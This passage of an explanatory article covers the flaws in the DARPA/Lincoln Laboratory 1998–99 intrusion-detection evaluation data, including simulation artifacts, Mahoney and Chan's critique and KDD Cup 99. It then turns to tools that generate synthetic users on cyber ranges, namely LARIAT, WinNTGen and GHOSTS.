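| Addresses of outside machines opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time-to-live values | 9 | 177 |
| TCP options (first four bytes) | 1 | 103 |
| TCP window sizes | 7 | 523 |
| Browsers and other programs named in web requests | 5 | 807 |
| Names given by mail senders in the "HELO" greeting | 3 | 1,839 |
| Versions of the remote-login program SSH | 1 | 32 |
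| Packets split into fragments | none | 0.45% |

TCP is the set of rules that most internet connections follow. Its options are extra settings a machine can request when it opens a connection, and its window size is how much data a machine will accept at one time.

The difference in sample size cannot explain the gap, although the real sample had about four times as many packets opening connections and larger samples usually contain more variety. New addresses kept appearing in the real traffic, where 53% appeared only in the second half, whereas half of the simulated addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. The real server also received fewer mail requests than the simulated base, yet these contained hundreds of times as many sender names.

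McHugh's guess about crud was also right. The real traffic had garbage in unused parts of packets, damaged packets with incorrect checksums, misspelled web headers, and mail commands containing binary data. Mahoney and Chan found none of these in the simulated traffic they checked.

Some of the contrast must come from the choice of server and the three years between the recordings. Four of the five most common programs in the real web requests were search-engine crawlers, and an Air Force base might have attracted fewer of them. But no plausible difference between sites would explain why the synthetic traffic had only 29 outside addresses.

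### Packets that had crossed one router too many

The best-known simulation artifact concerns the time to live (TTL), a number from 0 to 255 that the sending machine writes into every packet. Each router that forwards the packet subtracts one, and a router discards the packet if the number reaches zero. This keeps packets from circulating forever in a loop between badly configured routers. Operating systems commonly start the TTL at 64, 128 or 255.

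A harmless packet from one of the simulated users outside the base might leave the traffic-generating machine with a TTL of 128. The router at the edge of the base subtracts one, so the recorder inside the base captures the packet with a TTL of 127. If the packet had started with a TTL of 255, the recorder would have captured it with a TTL of 254.

An attack packet with the same false user address comes from a different physical machine, and the recorder captures it with a TTL of 126 or 253. The extra subtraction suggests that the packet crossed one more router. The TTLs show that the two packets came from different places even though they carry the same address.

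Mahoney and Chan attributed the TTL difference between attacks and background traffic to the Laboratory's use of separate machines to generate them. Their explanation is consistent with the Laboratory's introduction of a dedicated attack machine in 1999, which was meant to improve the labels. If they were right, this change may have let any detector that checked the TTL identify the attacks.

Outside machines are at many different distances from a real network, and their packets arrive with many different TTLs. Mahoney and Chan's server received packets with 177 of the 256 possible values, so a packet with a TTL of 126 or 253 would not have stood out.

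Brugger (2007), in *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*, wrote that all the malicious packets had a TTL of 126 or 253, while almost all the harmless ones had 127 or 254. Mahoney and Chan's own claim is narrower. They named seven types of attack with TTLs of 126 or 253, values that never occurred in the training traffic, so the artifact was serious but did not identify every attack.

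### A detector that reads one byte

To show how easily a detector could exploit such artifacts, Mahoney and Chan wrote one that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It has no information about attacks and examines only one byte of each packet that opens a connection to the base. During training, it records which of the 256 possible values occur. After that, it raises an alert whenever a new value appears, unless another new value appeared in the past minute.

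They used the first two weeks of the 1999 data to find promising bytes. They then trained the detector on the attack-free third week and tested it on the last two weeks, in which 177 attacks were visible to the recorder inside the base. Finally, they repeated the test after mixing in as many hours of traffic from their own server.

| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks caught | Simulated traffic: false alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks caught | Mixed traffic: false alarms |
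|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Source address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Source address, fourth byte | 71 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| TTL | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| TCP options, fourth byte | 15 | 2 | 0 | 255 |

The best version caught 45% of the attacks with 43 false alarms in ten days. The official limit was 100 false alarms, and the top four systems in the 1999 evaluation had caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. Each of the four bytes of the source address caught at least 64 attacks, so Mahoney and Chan's result did not depend on a lucky choice of byte.

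The detector worked because the simulated internet had so few users. After a week of training, it had seen nearly all of the harmless visitors, so a new visitor was usually an attacker. It even flagged attacks on public web and mail servers this way, although a real public server receives new harmless visitors all day.

Mixing in the real traffic ended this. Its thousands of real addresses probably covered almost every value a single byte can take, which left the detector with little to flag. The four attacks it still caught were all neptune floods, which used forged addresses from an unassigned part of the internet that really would have been unusual. The TTL version failed differently. It still detected a few attacks, but false alarms outnumbered those detections by more than eight to one.

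Some artifacts came from the way the Laboratory had built particular attacks. In the 1999 data, only two attacks opened mail connections without the usual greeting, whereas about 3% of the mail connections to the real server began without one. The simulated smurf attack, a flood that bounces packets off uninvolved machines, had faulty checksums that a real one should not produce. The Laboratory had imitated this attack, although it ran published attack code for most of the others.

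### What remained after mixing

Mahoney and Chan thought it was impractical to imitate internet traffic accurately, but that most of the simulated attacks were sound. They therefore proposed keeping the attacks and their labels and adding real background traffic. They changed the real packets' timestamps so that the packets appeared to arrive during the simulation.

They did not need to remove the simulated background first. Suppose a feature takes *r*ₛ different values in the simulated traffic and *r*ᵣ in the real traffic. The number in the mixture, *r*ₘ, must lie between these limits:

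max(*r*ₛ, *r*ᵣ) ≤ *r*ₘ ≤ *r*ₛ + *r*ᵣ

The simulated traffic has 29 addresses and the real traffic has 24,924, so the mixture has between 24,924 and 24,953, almost the same as the real traffic alone. When a simulation has far too little variety, the mixture's variety comes almost entirely from the real traffic.

Mahoney and Chan then tested five anomaly detectors, four of their own and a public one called SPADE. They also judged whether each detection was legitimate, meaning that the unusual feature was related to the attack. For example, a strange source address is a legitimate clue to a flood attack with forged addresses, but not to an attack on a public web server. They called their guidelines for these judgments "somewhat subjective". The table gives results at 100 false alarms, except for SPADE, which they allowed 200 because it detected so few attacks.

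| Detector | Simulated traffic: caught | Simulated traffic: legitimate | Mixed traffic: caught | Mixed traffic: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE, using source addresses | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Every detector caught less than half as many attacks on the mixed traffic, though a larger share of those detections was legitimate. However, SPADE's default mode, which uses the address and port of the machine receiving the connection and ignores the sender, caught eight attacks on the simulated traffic and between seven and nine on three different mixtures. Adding real traffic therefore harmed detection only where the detector had relied on a feature with an artifact.

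LERAD's results show that artifacts that made some attacks stand out were only part of the problem. LERAD learns rules that describe normal connections, then discards any that raise an alert on the last tenth of the training data, which has no labelled attacks. It discarded between 10% and 20% of its rules on the simulated traffic, but half on the mixed traffic. It also lost all 26 of its detections by source address, as expected, but its legitimate detections from the contents of connections fell too, from 22 to 8. The simulated background had been so regular that LERAD could keep rules that would raise too many false alarms on a real network.

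The remedy cannot help with services missing from the real traffic. The Florida server had no telnet and very little FTP, and Eyrie's users relied on both. The remedy also did not fix the destination addresses, because the real traffic added only one machine to the simulation's 16. All five of LERAD's remaining illegitimate detections came from destination addresses.

A detector can also defeat the mixing by learning what is normal for each machine separately. It would then compare visitors to a simulated server only with earlier visitors to that server, so the set of familiar addresses would again be small. To prevent this, Mahoney and Chan had to study how each detector worked and sometimes change the detector or the traffic. That is difficult with a commercial product whose workings are secret.

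Their real traffic may also have contained attacks. They found 33 suspicious web requests in it by hand and knew there could be more. A detector that trains on real attacks may learn to treat similar ones as normal, so the results on mixed traffic could be somewhat too low. They also had only one source of real traffic, and privacy would usually prevent others from sharing theirs. Another laboratory that follows the same procedure with different background traffic will get different numbers.

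### Quiet nights and sudden bursts

Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) studied how the traffic changes from one moment to the next, which counting values across whole weeks doesn't show. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* describes what they found using a tool they had built at Carleton University in Canada. NetADHICT sorts packets into a tree, where each branch tests whether a packet has a certain short string of bytes at a certain position. The tool adds a branch when a group grows too large and removes branches that stay nearly empty. It redraws the tree every ten minutes.

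The tree changed slowly on the real networks that Brown and colleagues had studied, because the same machines kept having the same kinds of conversation. On the 1999 data it kept changing abruptly; in one ten-minute step, the number of packets fell from 2,843 to 350 and many of the groups emptied at once.

They compared a week of the 1999 data with a week from their own laboratory, which had half a dozen servers and a little over a dozen desktop machines. The totals were almost the same, at 7.3 million and 7.1 million packets. But at night the simulated base sometimes produced only a few hundred packets in ten minutes, while the laboratory always produced thousands. Real computers keep exchanging traffic after their users go home. Most of Eyrie's computers were only addresses on a gateway, which probably explains why so little traffic remained when the scripts stopped.

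The data also contained unexplained bursts of DNS lookups. Between 00:40 and 00:50 on 17 March 1999, DNS made up 60% of the packets. Most of the rest came from routers exchanging routes and machines checking the time, neither of which normally needs many lookups.

This comparison is weaker than Mahoney and Chan's. The laboratory's recording was much newer and came from one small network, and the wider range of protocols in use by then could account for some of the differences. Brown and colleagues also did not run any intrusion detection systems, so they could not say how much the bursts had affected the published results. They do show that traffic with realistic totals can have very unrealistic timing. The Laboratory had matched average traffic for each quarter of an hour, but traffic can vary greatly within that time without changing the average.

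### KDD Cup 99

Most people who used the Laboratory's data after 1999 probably never saw the packets. KDD Cup 99, the contest dataset made from the 1998 network recordings, was a table with one row for each connection. The contest had 25 participants, but the table was later used in a huge number of machine-learning papers. Brown and colleagues point out that the artifacts were apparent only to network experts, and only after a lot of manual work. Someone who just wanted a table to test a new algorithm on had little chance of noticing them.

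The conversion removed some of the flaws. The rows describe connections by features such as duration, service and number of bytes, but leave out TTLs and addresses, so an algorithm could not use those two artifacts directly. Mahoney and Chan had also examined only the 1999 recordings. They expected the 1998 data to have the same problems because the Laboratory had made it in the same way, but they did not check. KDD Cup 99 certainly inherited McHugh's original problem, since its harmless connections came from a simulation that nobody had validated and its attacks came in a mix that no real site would see.

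Brugger reported in a data-mining newsletter that by 2007 several network security researchers would reject any paper based solely on the DARPA data. But data-mining researchers were still publishing such papers in respectable venues, and Brugger listed five examples from the previous couple of years. He asked these researchers to stop using KDD Cup 99, the websites that hosted it to add a warning, and reviewers to mark down or reject papers that relied on it alone.

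Two years later, Brown and colleagues found the Laboratory's datasets still in use. They attributed this to the lack of other public datasets for testing intrusion detection, of which there were very few. The privacy worries that had led the Laboratory to simulate its traffic had also kept better alternatives from appearing.

### What the Laboratory conceded, and which results hold up

Lincoln Laboratory never published a point-by-point answer to its critics. In 2001, after McHugh's article had appeared, *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann still described the background traffic as realistic.

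Mell and colleagues came closer to a reply in 2003. They summarised McHugh's critique gently, as a set of suggestions for extending the evaluations, among them "calibrated sets of background traffic". But they also acknowledged that an anomaly detector may learn artifacts of a test, such as window sizes, typing speed and the length of connections, and do well without detecting any real attacks. They added that such clues are hard to predict, which is a fair defence of the people who built the test bed but doesn't make the scores more reliable.

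Their better argument was that every alternative has serious problems too. Recordings of real traffic raise privacy problems and are difficult to clean. Nobody can be sure of finding every attack in them, so nobody can be sure which alerts are false. With simulated traffic, the testers at least know which events are attacks. Mahoney and Chan had accepted a similar trade-off when they kept the simulated attacks because they were labeled.

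The effect of the flaws depends on the detector. A signature system will usually find its pattern whatever the surrounding traffic looks like. Brugger tested Snort, a widely used signature system, on the DARPA data and thought the data still useful for measuring how many attacks such a system detects, but considered the false-alarm results meaningless. The judgement about false alarms follows from McHugh's argument about crud, because some signatures look for violations of the TCP rules that harmless machines commit all the time. Reviewers at security conferences were not persuaded that even the detection results were worth publishing.

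The problem is worst for network anomaly detectors, because the background traffic determines both how many false alarms they raise and which attacks they detect, since they learn what is normal from it.

Detectors that read the Solaris audit records may have avoided many of these problems. Mahoney and Chan had not examined the records, but they noted that real hardware and software had produced them, so the shortage of addresses and the strange TTLs did not necessarily affect them. The users were still scripts, which matters little for a detector that watches for requests no normal program makes. But a detector meant to learn how a particular person works would have learned a script's behavior instead.

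## How does LARIAT make a computer behave as if someone were using it?

Lincoln Laboratory's 1998 and 1999 datasets were recordings, so they could not react to a detector's actions. Haines and colleagues point out that the datasets therefore could not be used to test detectors that query a computer for more information when something looks suspicious, or detectors that respond to an attack by changing the network. A recording cannot show what the attacker and the users would have done after the change. A separate DARPA evaluation had tested such systems live, but staff had to set it up and run it again for each system.

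The Laboratory's next project was LARIAT, the Lincoln Adaptable Real-time Information Assurance Testbed. ("Information assurance" is a military term that covers protecting data, noticing tampering and responding to it.) LARIAT is a set of programs that other organisations can install in their own laboratories to generate users and attacks live, as often as they like. Its designers mostly wanted to automate work that had worn out the staff of the earlier test bed. Attacks had failed and machines had crashed for reasons that were hard to predict. Confirming that an attack had worked, cleaning up after it and scoring the alerts had been much more complicated than expected.

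The first version of LARIAT kept the 1999 methods for imitating users. One Linux machine appeared to be many computers, and scripts typed at a human pace. The Laboratory changed its method when it added Windows.

### A run from start to finish

A LARIAT run has eight stages, and the operator does only the first by hand. For example, to test a detector on ordinary weekday traffic with a break-in at 2 p.m., the operator uses a control program called the director to pick a traffic profile, the attack and its time. The profile sets the kinds of users, the services they use and the hours they keep. A graph shows how many sessions should start in each quarter of an hour. The operator can redraw it for a single service, such as file transfers, or raise all the traffic by one factor. The ready-made profiles came from traffic at a US Air Force base.

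The next stage checks that the machines and services can be reached, though in 2001 this was only a placeholder. The director then ends sessions left over from the last run, resets accounts and clears logs, so that every run starts from the same state. It sends the profile to the traffic generators, which write and schedule a script for every user session of the coming day. LARIAT also sets up whatever the attack needs to work, such as a file server that accepts anonymous users.

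The traffic then runs, and the operator can watch it live, although monitoring adds traffic that can interfere with the test. After the attack, a script searches the attacker's logs and the victim's machine for evidence that it succeeded, so that a detector isn't penalized for missing an attack that failed. Finally, other scripts undo the damage and archive the traffic scripts so that the operator can replay them.

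It is unclear how much of the scoring LARIAT automated. *LARIAT* (Rossey, Cunningham and colleagues, 2002) lists scoring of detectors among the system's functions. But slides from the year before, *LARIAT* (Rossey, Rabek and colleagues, 2001), mark both reading the detector's output and scoring it as future work, and so does a diagram in a Laboratory thesis from 2003. The early LARIAT certainly verified attacks, but an operator may still have had to match alerts to them.

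The 2001 slides list 50 attacks against nine operating systems. LARIAT could also chain attacks into a scenario, in which each step starts only after the steps it depends on have finished. In one example, the attacker scans the network, identifies a web server, breaks into it, downloads more attack code and uses it to gain full control.

### Did LARIAT fix the old artifacts?

LARIAT appeared before Mahoney and Chan published their comparison with a real server, but some of its design choices already helped with the problems it described. For example, an operator could give the attacker an address that the traffic generator was also using for harmless users. A detector that merely flagged unfamiliar addresses would then have missed the attack, although this method did very well on the 1999 data.

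The volume problem that McHugh raised also became easier to solve. The slides list traffic rates of up to 100 megabits a second, more than two thousand times the 1999 average.

Variety improved much less. In the basic set-up that Haines and colleagues describe, one generator simulated 26 machines inside the organisation, the other simulated 56 outside it, and a separate machine stood in for more than 2,500 web servers. An operator could add more, but 56 outside machines is far fewer than the 24,924 outside addresses that Mahoney and Chan counted at one university server.

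### Why Windows needed a different approach

The Linux generators wrote all their scripts before the run began, so their users could not react to anything. If a server crashed at ten in the morning, the synthetic users kept trying to log in to it for the rest of the day.

The scripts also imitated a kind of computer that most offices did not use. The thesis *WinNTGen* (Boothe-Rabek, 2003) cites browser statistics showing Microsoft systems on 80% to 90% of workstations. But the harmless Windows traffic in the 1999 data consisted of telnet sessions opened from Linux machines, an automatic browser visiting a fixed set of pages, and a few administrative jobs done by hand. It left out many of the protocols that Windows machines use to communicate with each other.

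UNIX users of the period mostly typed commands, so a script could imitate them by sending characters. Windows users click on things, and a single click can start several network exchanges. When someone opens a shortcut to a shared folder for the first time, Windows looks up the server's address, proves the user's identity to the server and then fetches the list of files. To fake this traffic, a programmer would have to reproduce every protocol involved, including Microsoft's peculiarities. Boothe-Rabek's program, WinNTGen, instead operates the real application, so Windows generates the traffic itself.

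Boothe-Rabek originally wanted one Windows machine to appear as many machines, as the Linux generators did. The first design intercepted applications' requests for network connections and gave each user a different address. It missed traffic that began deep inside Windows, such as file sharing, and Windows would still identify all the addresses to servers as one machine. The second design altered packets just before they left the computer, but some packets contain the machine's identity in a form the sender cannot edit. Kerberos, which Windows uses to verify users' identities, encrypts the client's network address with a key that belongs to the server.

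WinNTGen therefore simulates one user per Windows machine, while a Linux generator could simulate thousands. Boothe-Rabek suggested reducing the hardware cost by running several virtual machines on one powerful computer, as cyber ranges now do.

### From logging in to logging out

WinNTGen has two parts. The first replaces the Windows component that handles logging in. When the synthetic user's working day starts, it enters a name and password in the ordinary login box, so the login is indistinguishable to Windows from a person's. The second part is in the user's startup folder, so Windows launches it after the login. It loads a separate module for each application, and the modules operate Internet Explorer, the mail program Outlook, and the file browser Windows Explorer. At the end of the day, the second part logs the user out.

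Because the programs are real, the synthetic user's activity leaves records on the computer as well as on the network. The browser, for example, keeps copies of the pages it has visited. Boothe-Rabek thought this detail was important for security software on the computer, which may look for suspicious sequences of user actions. Real programs also create traffic on their own. Outlook, for instance, checked the inbox at intervals while the synthetic user did nothing.

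The software also leaves its own traces. It changes the Windows setting that names the login component, adds a box to the login screen and waits for commands on a network port. The director's messages to that port appear in the network recording just before the synthetic user logs in. An intruder or a detector on the machine could find any of these simulation artifacts.

The synthetic users also left out some things that real users do. The folder-browsing module never opened a file, because opening files would have started other programs and slowed the machine over a long run. A user could leave the browser to send an email and return to the same page, but could not copy a link from the page into the message.

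### Seven people, one week

Boothe-Rabek wrote a plug-in to record what people did in Internet Explorer and Windows Explorer. Seven members of the Laboratory's information assurance group used it for a week during their normal work. A program then split each person's record by window, counted how often one action followed another, and measured how long the person waited in between.

The result is a first-order Markov model, meaning that the chance of each next action depends only on the current one. These are some of its probabilities for web browsing:

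| Current action | Follow a link | Go back | Choose a favourite | Visit another address | Close the browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a link | 50% | 25% | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Go back | 60% | 12% | 0.1% | 24% | 4% |
| Visit another address | 29% | 11% | 1% | 55% | 4% |

Some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. "Visit another address" covers all visits to addresses whose source the plug-in could not identify, such as those the person typed or clicked on in an email.

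The first row is based on about 2,100 recorded actions, so its percentages are fairly stable for these seven people. The row for what people did after choosing a favourite, which the table omits, is based on only 49. All seven worked in one security research group, so although WinNTGen allows for different classes of user, such as secretaries and developers, the browsing data cannot show how their habits differ.

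Many of the recorded waits were very short, but a few were extremely long, because people read, take phone calls and go to lunch. No single standard distribution fitted both, so Boothe-Rabek joined two. If *D*(*x*) is the probability that a wait lasts at most *x* seconds, and *b* is the breakpoint between short and long waits, then:

*D*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/*λ*) for *x* ≤ *b*

*D*(*x*) = 1 − (*β*/*x*)^*α* for *x* > *b*

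The first line is an exponential distribution. The second is a Pareto distribution, which has a "heavy tail", meaning that very long waits are rare but much less rare than under the exponential. For each pair of actions, Boothe-Rabek set the breakpoint between the shortest 60% of waits and the longest 40%. The breakpoint then determined *λ* and *β*. *α*, which controls how quickly the tail thins out, was 1.1 for every pair because there were too few long waits to estimate it separately for each one.

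The wait between following one link and the next has *b* = 10 seconds, *λ* = 10.99 and *β* = 6.29. About 8% of these waits last longer than a minute, and 0.7% longer than ten minutes. The automated browsing in the 1999 data used a purely exponential distribution, which would have produced a pause of ten minutes or more about twice in a billion clicks if the average gap were 30 seconds.

### Three steps of a synthetic user

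WinNTGen picks the next action, draws a waiting time specific to the current and next actions, waits, and then carries out the next action. The example below uses made-up random numbers between 0 and 1 and the usual method of turning them into waiting times. A number below 0.6 gives a short wait from the exponential part, and a higher one gives a long wait from the Pareto part.

The user has just followed a link. The first random number is 0.62. A number from 0 to 0.50 means following another link and one from 0.50 to 0.75 means going back, so the user will go back. For this pair *λ* is 16.48. The second number is 0.30, which gives a wait of −16.48 × ln(1 − 0.30), or about 6 seconds. WinNTGen waits and then makes Internet Explorer go back. The browser already has a copy of the previous page, so it may send nothing over the network.

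Now the "Go back" row applies. The next number, 0.41, falls within the 60% for following a link. The number for the wait, 0.90, is in the Pareto part, so the wait is 6.29 ÷ (1 − 0.90)^(1/1.1), or about 51 seconds. The browser then fetches the new page and all its images in a burst of packets.

The user is back in the "Follow a link" row. A draw of 0.85 falls in the range for visiting another address, and a draw of 0.50 gives a wait of about 8 seconds.

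To someone watching the network, this looks like a person who glanced at a page, went back, read for a while, followed another link and then went somewhere else. WinNTGen can also scale the waits by the hour, so that all the synthetic users slow down at lunchtime. The synthetic users have no reason for choosing one page over another, and the model does not represent how a link looks, which favourites people prefer or how they refine a search. Boothe-Rabek's first suggestion for making the model more complex was to give users daily goals, so that they would browse for pages related to their work.

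The published timings appear to contain a small mistake. At 10 seconds, the exponential part of the link-to-link distribution has reached 0.60, but the Pareto part starts at only 0.40. With the sampling method used above, no link-to-link wait would last between about 10 and 14.5 seconds. The program may have handled this differently. If it did not, its simulated users had an unrealistic gap in their timing.

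### Setting a rate instead of copying a person

Boothe-Rabek did not record anyone using Outlook. The experimenter chooses how often each action should occur, and works backwards to the transition probabilities. If *πᵢ* is the share of all actions that are of type *i*, and *pᵢⱼ* is the probability that action *j* follows action *i*, then for every *j*:

*πⱼ* = Σᵢ *πᵢ* *pᵢⱼ*

The user must perform each action as often as the chosen rates require. In Boothe-Rabek's example, the user checks for mail 20 times a minute, sends four messages, opens Outlook three times and closes it three times. That makes 30 actions a minute, one every two seconds, and the shares are 20/30, 4/30, 3/30 and 3/30. Several sets of probabilities satisfy the equations, and the experimenter can pick any of them.

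Boothe-Rabek acknowledged that these timings are unrealistic for an office worker and recommended the method for putting a system under load. Once a test is running, the load traffic is easy to mistake for realistic use, because a real copy of Outlook sends the packets in either case.

### Making the same day happen twice

Because WinNTGen's users choose their actions at random, two runs with the same profile will differ. An experimenter who wants to compare two detectors, or to look again at something odd, may need the same actions in the same order. WinNTGen therefore records every action it generates and can feed the list back to the modules one action at a time.

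A replayed user, however, can't react to events, because its actions are fixed. In a normal run, a user who finds a server down can try a different one. In a replay, if the second detector blocks a connection that the first one allowed, the user will carry on as though the connection had worked. A fixed random seed, which Uetz and colleagues recommend, would repeat the random choices and still let the software respond to a failure, but the two runs could differ after that.

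Wright, Connelly and colleagues (2010) also addressed repeatability in a later paper from the Laboratory, *Generating Client Workloads and High-Fidelity Network Traffic*. They too used statistical models of users to operate real desktop programs. To make an isolated network seem connected to the internet, they replayed recorded exchanges with remote services and adapted them to what the programs requested. Their example experiment compared a Windows computer's resource use with and without anti-virus software. That comparison only requires the synthetic user to keep the computer plausibly busy, and equally busy both times, so it is a weak test of whether the synthetic user could pass for a person.

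### What did the 2003 tests show?

Boothe-Rabek tested WinNTGen on a network of four machines: the director, a Windows XP workstation with the synthetic user, a machine that recorded the traffic, and a server for logins, mail and shared folders. The browser could reach the real web. The synthetic user logged in, worked for four hours and logged out. A person then carried out the same actions, and Boothe-Rabek compared parts of the two recordings.

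The logins produced effectively the same packets. The recordings differed only in packet order, because Windows does several things at once during a login. Logouts varied in the same way.

Email traffic differed more from a real user's. WinNTGen looked up the recipient, wrote the message and sent it in under a second, while a person pauses between those steps. It also produced none of the traffic that Outlook generates when autocompleting a name. A detector could find these emails by timing the steps, but not by checking whether the messages are well formed.

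A second test removed all the waits and measured how many packets one computer could produce with up to eight copies of WinNTGen running. With Outlook, more copies did not raise the packet rate, because they all controlled the same program. With Internet Explorer, the rate rose until the copies were competing for the computer's memory and processor.

The first test is good evidence that a synthetic user and a person produce nearly the same network traffic when they do the same things. It doesn't show whether people would do those things in that order, because the person was following the program's list.

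A second week of recordings from the same seven people would have shown whether the model got the overall pattern of their actions right. Boothe-Rabek argued that comparing the chosen actions with a real user's would not be meaningful, because the model was not meant to predict what anyone would do next, but a model can reproduce the overall pattern without predicting each click. Boothe-Rabek also saw no point in testing whether the traffic was self-similar, meaning bursty over seconds, minutes and hours alike, because heavy-tailed waits guarantee it. If they do, finding self-similarity in the output cannot show that the users are realistic.

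Boothe-Rabek had not recorded when people logged in and out, and arbitrarily set the working day at 8:30 to 5:00, with random variation. A detector that looks for logins at unusual times would have learned these assumed hours as normal.

### LARIAT in 2016

By the time Braje described the Laboratory's range tools, LARIAT was one of several that worked together. They share a description of the planned network, called the Common Cyber Event Representation, which lists its computers, connections and firewall rules. A program called ALIVE uses the description to build the virtual machines, servers and user accounts, and LARIAT uses it to supply the simulated users. Previously, the people who built a range and the people who set up its traffic often worked from separate descriptions and wasted time reconciling them. A single description also lets software check for mistakes before anyone uses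 expensive time on the range.

LARIAT had split into two layers. "Actuators" operate the applications, and a separate modelling language determines what the user does. Someone can write a small model of searching the web and another of writing a Word document, and combine them into an analyst who looks up facts on a topic and puts them in a report. Such users come closer to the purposeful ones Boothe-Rabek had wanted. If the mail server fails, the user can switch to webmail. Each user runs mostly on its own, because a central server could not hand out every action fast enough for the tens or hundreds of thousands of users on a large range.

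Most actuators control an application through programming hooks. Many applications have none, so the Laboratory also built K0ALA, which works from the picture on the screen. To open a website, it finds the address bar in the image, moves the mouse there, clicks and types. It does this from outside the computer, through the keyboard, screen and mouse connections or through remote-desktop software. The "0" in the name stands for "0 Artifact". K0ALA avoids the most obvious trace that WinNTGen left, a control program running in the user's session. However, a remote-desktop service on the machine could also be a trace.

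Braje acknowledged that the Laboratory had only just begun to model groups of users who work towards a shared goal, such as the staff of an air operations centre who each prepare part of the day's flying orders. The simulated users also could not yet handle unexpected events, such as a pop-up message.

A large range also needs constant supervision. LARIAT's users report their state to a control server, which resends instructions to any that have the wrong ones, and staff can quickly see which users have stopped responding. In a graph from one day of a red-team exercise, successful website visits drop sharply about halfway through. Braje suggests that an overloaded web server or a badly configured router could be the cause. False alarms measured after the drop would have occurred against different background traffic from those measured before it, so it is worth keeping a record of the users'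 successful actions with the results.

### Who can use LARIAT, and who could check it?

Use of LARIAT is restricted to the US military and, under certain conditions, some academic organisations, but its approach has spread more widely. In 2015, people from US Cyber Command and Lincoln Laboratory founded SimSpace, a company that sells cyber ranges. SimSpace's *Cyber Readiness, Evolved* advertises "user and adversary emulation" as part of the company's product. One founder, Lee Rossey, was first author of the 2001 and 2002 presentations of LARIAT. According to SimSpace's *Lee Rossey*, he led LARIAT's deployment at the Laboratory before becoming the company's chief technology officer.

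SimSpace's ranges are now widely used. According to eSecurity Planet's author profile *Lee Rossey* (2026), US Cyber Command uses the platform for its Persistent Cyber Training Environment. In slides for a US intelligence research agency, SimSpace (2023) counted four of the five largest US banks among its customers. People and ideas moved from the Laboratory to the company, but this does not show that SimSpace's synthetic users run on LARIAT's code or that tests of one would apply to the other.

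The Laboratory's own advice sets a high standard for models like these. In *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges*, Hwang and Bush (2015) rate simulators and replayed recordings as equally realistic, but say that only simulators can respond to events. They describe good simulators as expensive and based on models that experts have thoroughly validated.

Little has been published to show that LARIAT's users meet that standard. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's page *Lee M. Rossey* lists six of his publications there from 2001 to 2010, and none of the titles mentions a comparison between synthetic and real users. Boothe-Rabek compared packets, but only for one user on one computer. Braje explains why operating real applications should produce realistic traffic, but gives no measurements of how realistic it is. Neither compared the synthetic traffic with traffic from a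 working network, as Mahoney and Chan did for the 1999 data. The restrictions on LARIAT make it hard for outsiders to make that comparison.

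## How do later user models decide what a synthetic user does next?

Protonuke sends web, mail and remote-login traffic at random intervals without modeling a user. It ships with minimega, Sandia National Laboratories' software for running large numbers of virtual machines. LARIAT's Windows users drew each action from a table of probabilities. Most later designs also operate real programs, but they take the next action from a written schedule, a person's recorded habits, a set of goals or a language model.

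### GHOSTS and its timelines

GHOSTS is free software from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Defense Department. In *GHOSTS in the Machine*, Updyke, Dobson and colleagues (2018) wanted to fill military training exercises with synthetic users whose activity trainees could not tell from a person's. They call these users non-player characters, a term from video games. Each character has a role and tasks, and may be friendly, neutral or hostile. A client program on the character's computer carries out the tasks, and it works the same way whether the character is a spy or an office administrator.

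The client reads its tasks from a file called a timeline. Each entry names a handler, the part of the client that operates one kind of application. In 2018 the handlers covered web browsing, terminal commands, email and office documents. A timeline can specify an exact action, repeat it in a loop or, for everything except email, let the client choose at random. In one browser mode the client follows random links on the page it has opened, as a user notes in *Question regarding detailed/formal documentation*. Handlers run at the same time, so a character can browse public websites every five minutes and open an internal page every fifteen.

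In a sample entry from the documentation by CMU SEI, the user unpacks a downloaded file:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Handler | Command | Uses the Windows command prompt |
| Hours | 00:00 to 24:00 | May run at any time of day |
| Loop | False | Runs once |
| Delay before | 10,000 milliseconds | Waits ten seconds |
| Command | Change folder | Goes to the user's Downloads folder |
| Further commands | Unpack, open, list | Unpacks "italian_breakfast.zip" into a new folder, opens the folder and lists the files |
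| Delay after | 10 milliseconds | Moves on almost at once |

A command prompt starts on the machine and launches PowerShell, Windows' scripting tool. A new folder and its files appear on the disk. Depending on the machine's settings, its logs record the programs starting and the files changing. Almost the only network traffic is the client's report to the server. Intruders also unpack archives from the command line, so this entry produces harmless activity that could cause a false alarm. But it includes no reason for the user to open the archive and no instructions for handling a missing file.

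In one two-week exercise, 100 characters ran for a total of 34,579 hours and carried out 1,652,958 timeline operations. Each character averaged one operation every 75 seconds. The running time comes to about 346 hours per character, slightly more than two weeks, so the clients evidently stayed on day and night. The clients also exchanged 3,726,842 messages with the server to fetch instructions and report results, more than two for every operation. If those messages crossed the network the trainees were watching, they would be an obvious simulation artifact. Updyke and colleagues therefore wanted all control traffic kept out of the trainees' view.

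The characters were busiest in the first week, until the organisers reduced their activity after feedback from observers and trainees. The organisers based the pace on what seemed reasonable to people in the exercise, not on measurements of a real office. Of the 62 trainees in three such exercises, 22 answered a survey and generally rated the realism highly, but their ratings covered the whole exercise, including its storyline.

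A fixed timeline has little variety. In *Generating realistic background traffic Using GHOSTS framework*, Defer (2023) warns that trainees soon learn the patterns of repetitive traffic, ignore it and spot the attack directly. An anomaly detector could do the same. Defer addresses this with two programs. The first takes a packet recording of someone's web use, finds the periods of activity, identifies what the person was doing and builds a Markov chain from those activities. The second spreads similar activity over new GHOSTS timelines. This works because a GHOSTS client executes a timeline regardless of how it was produced, so almost any user model can supply the timelines.

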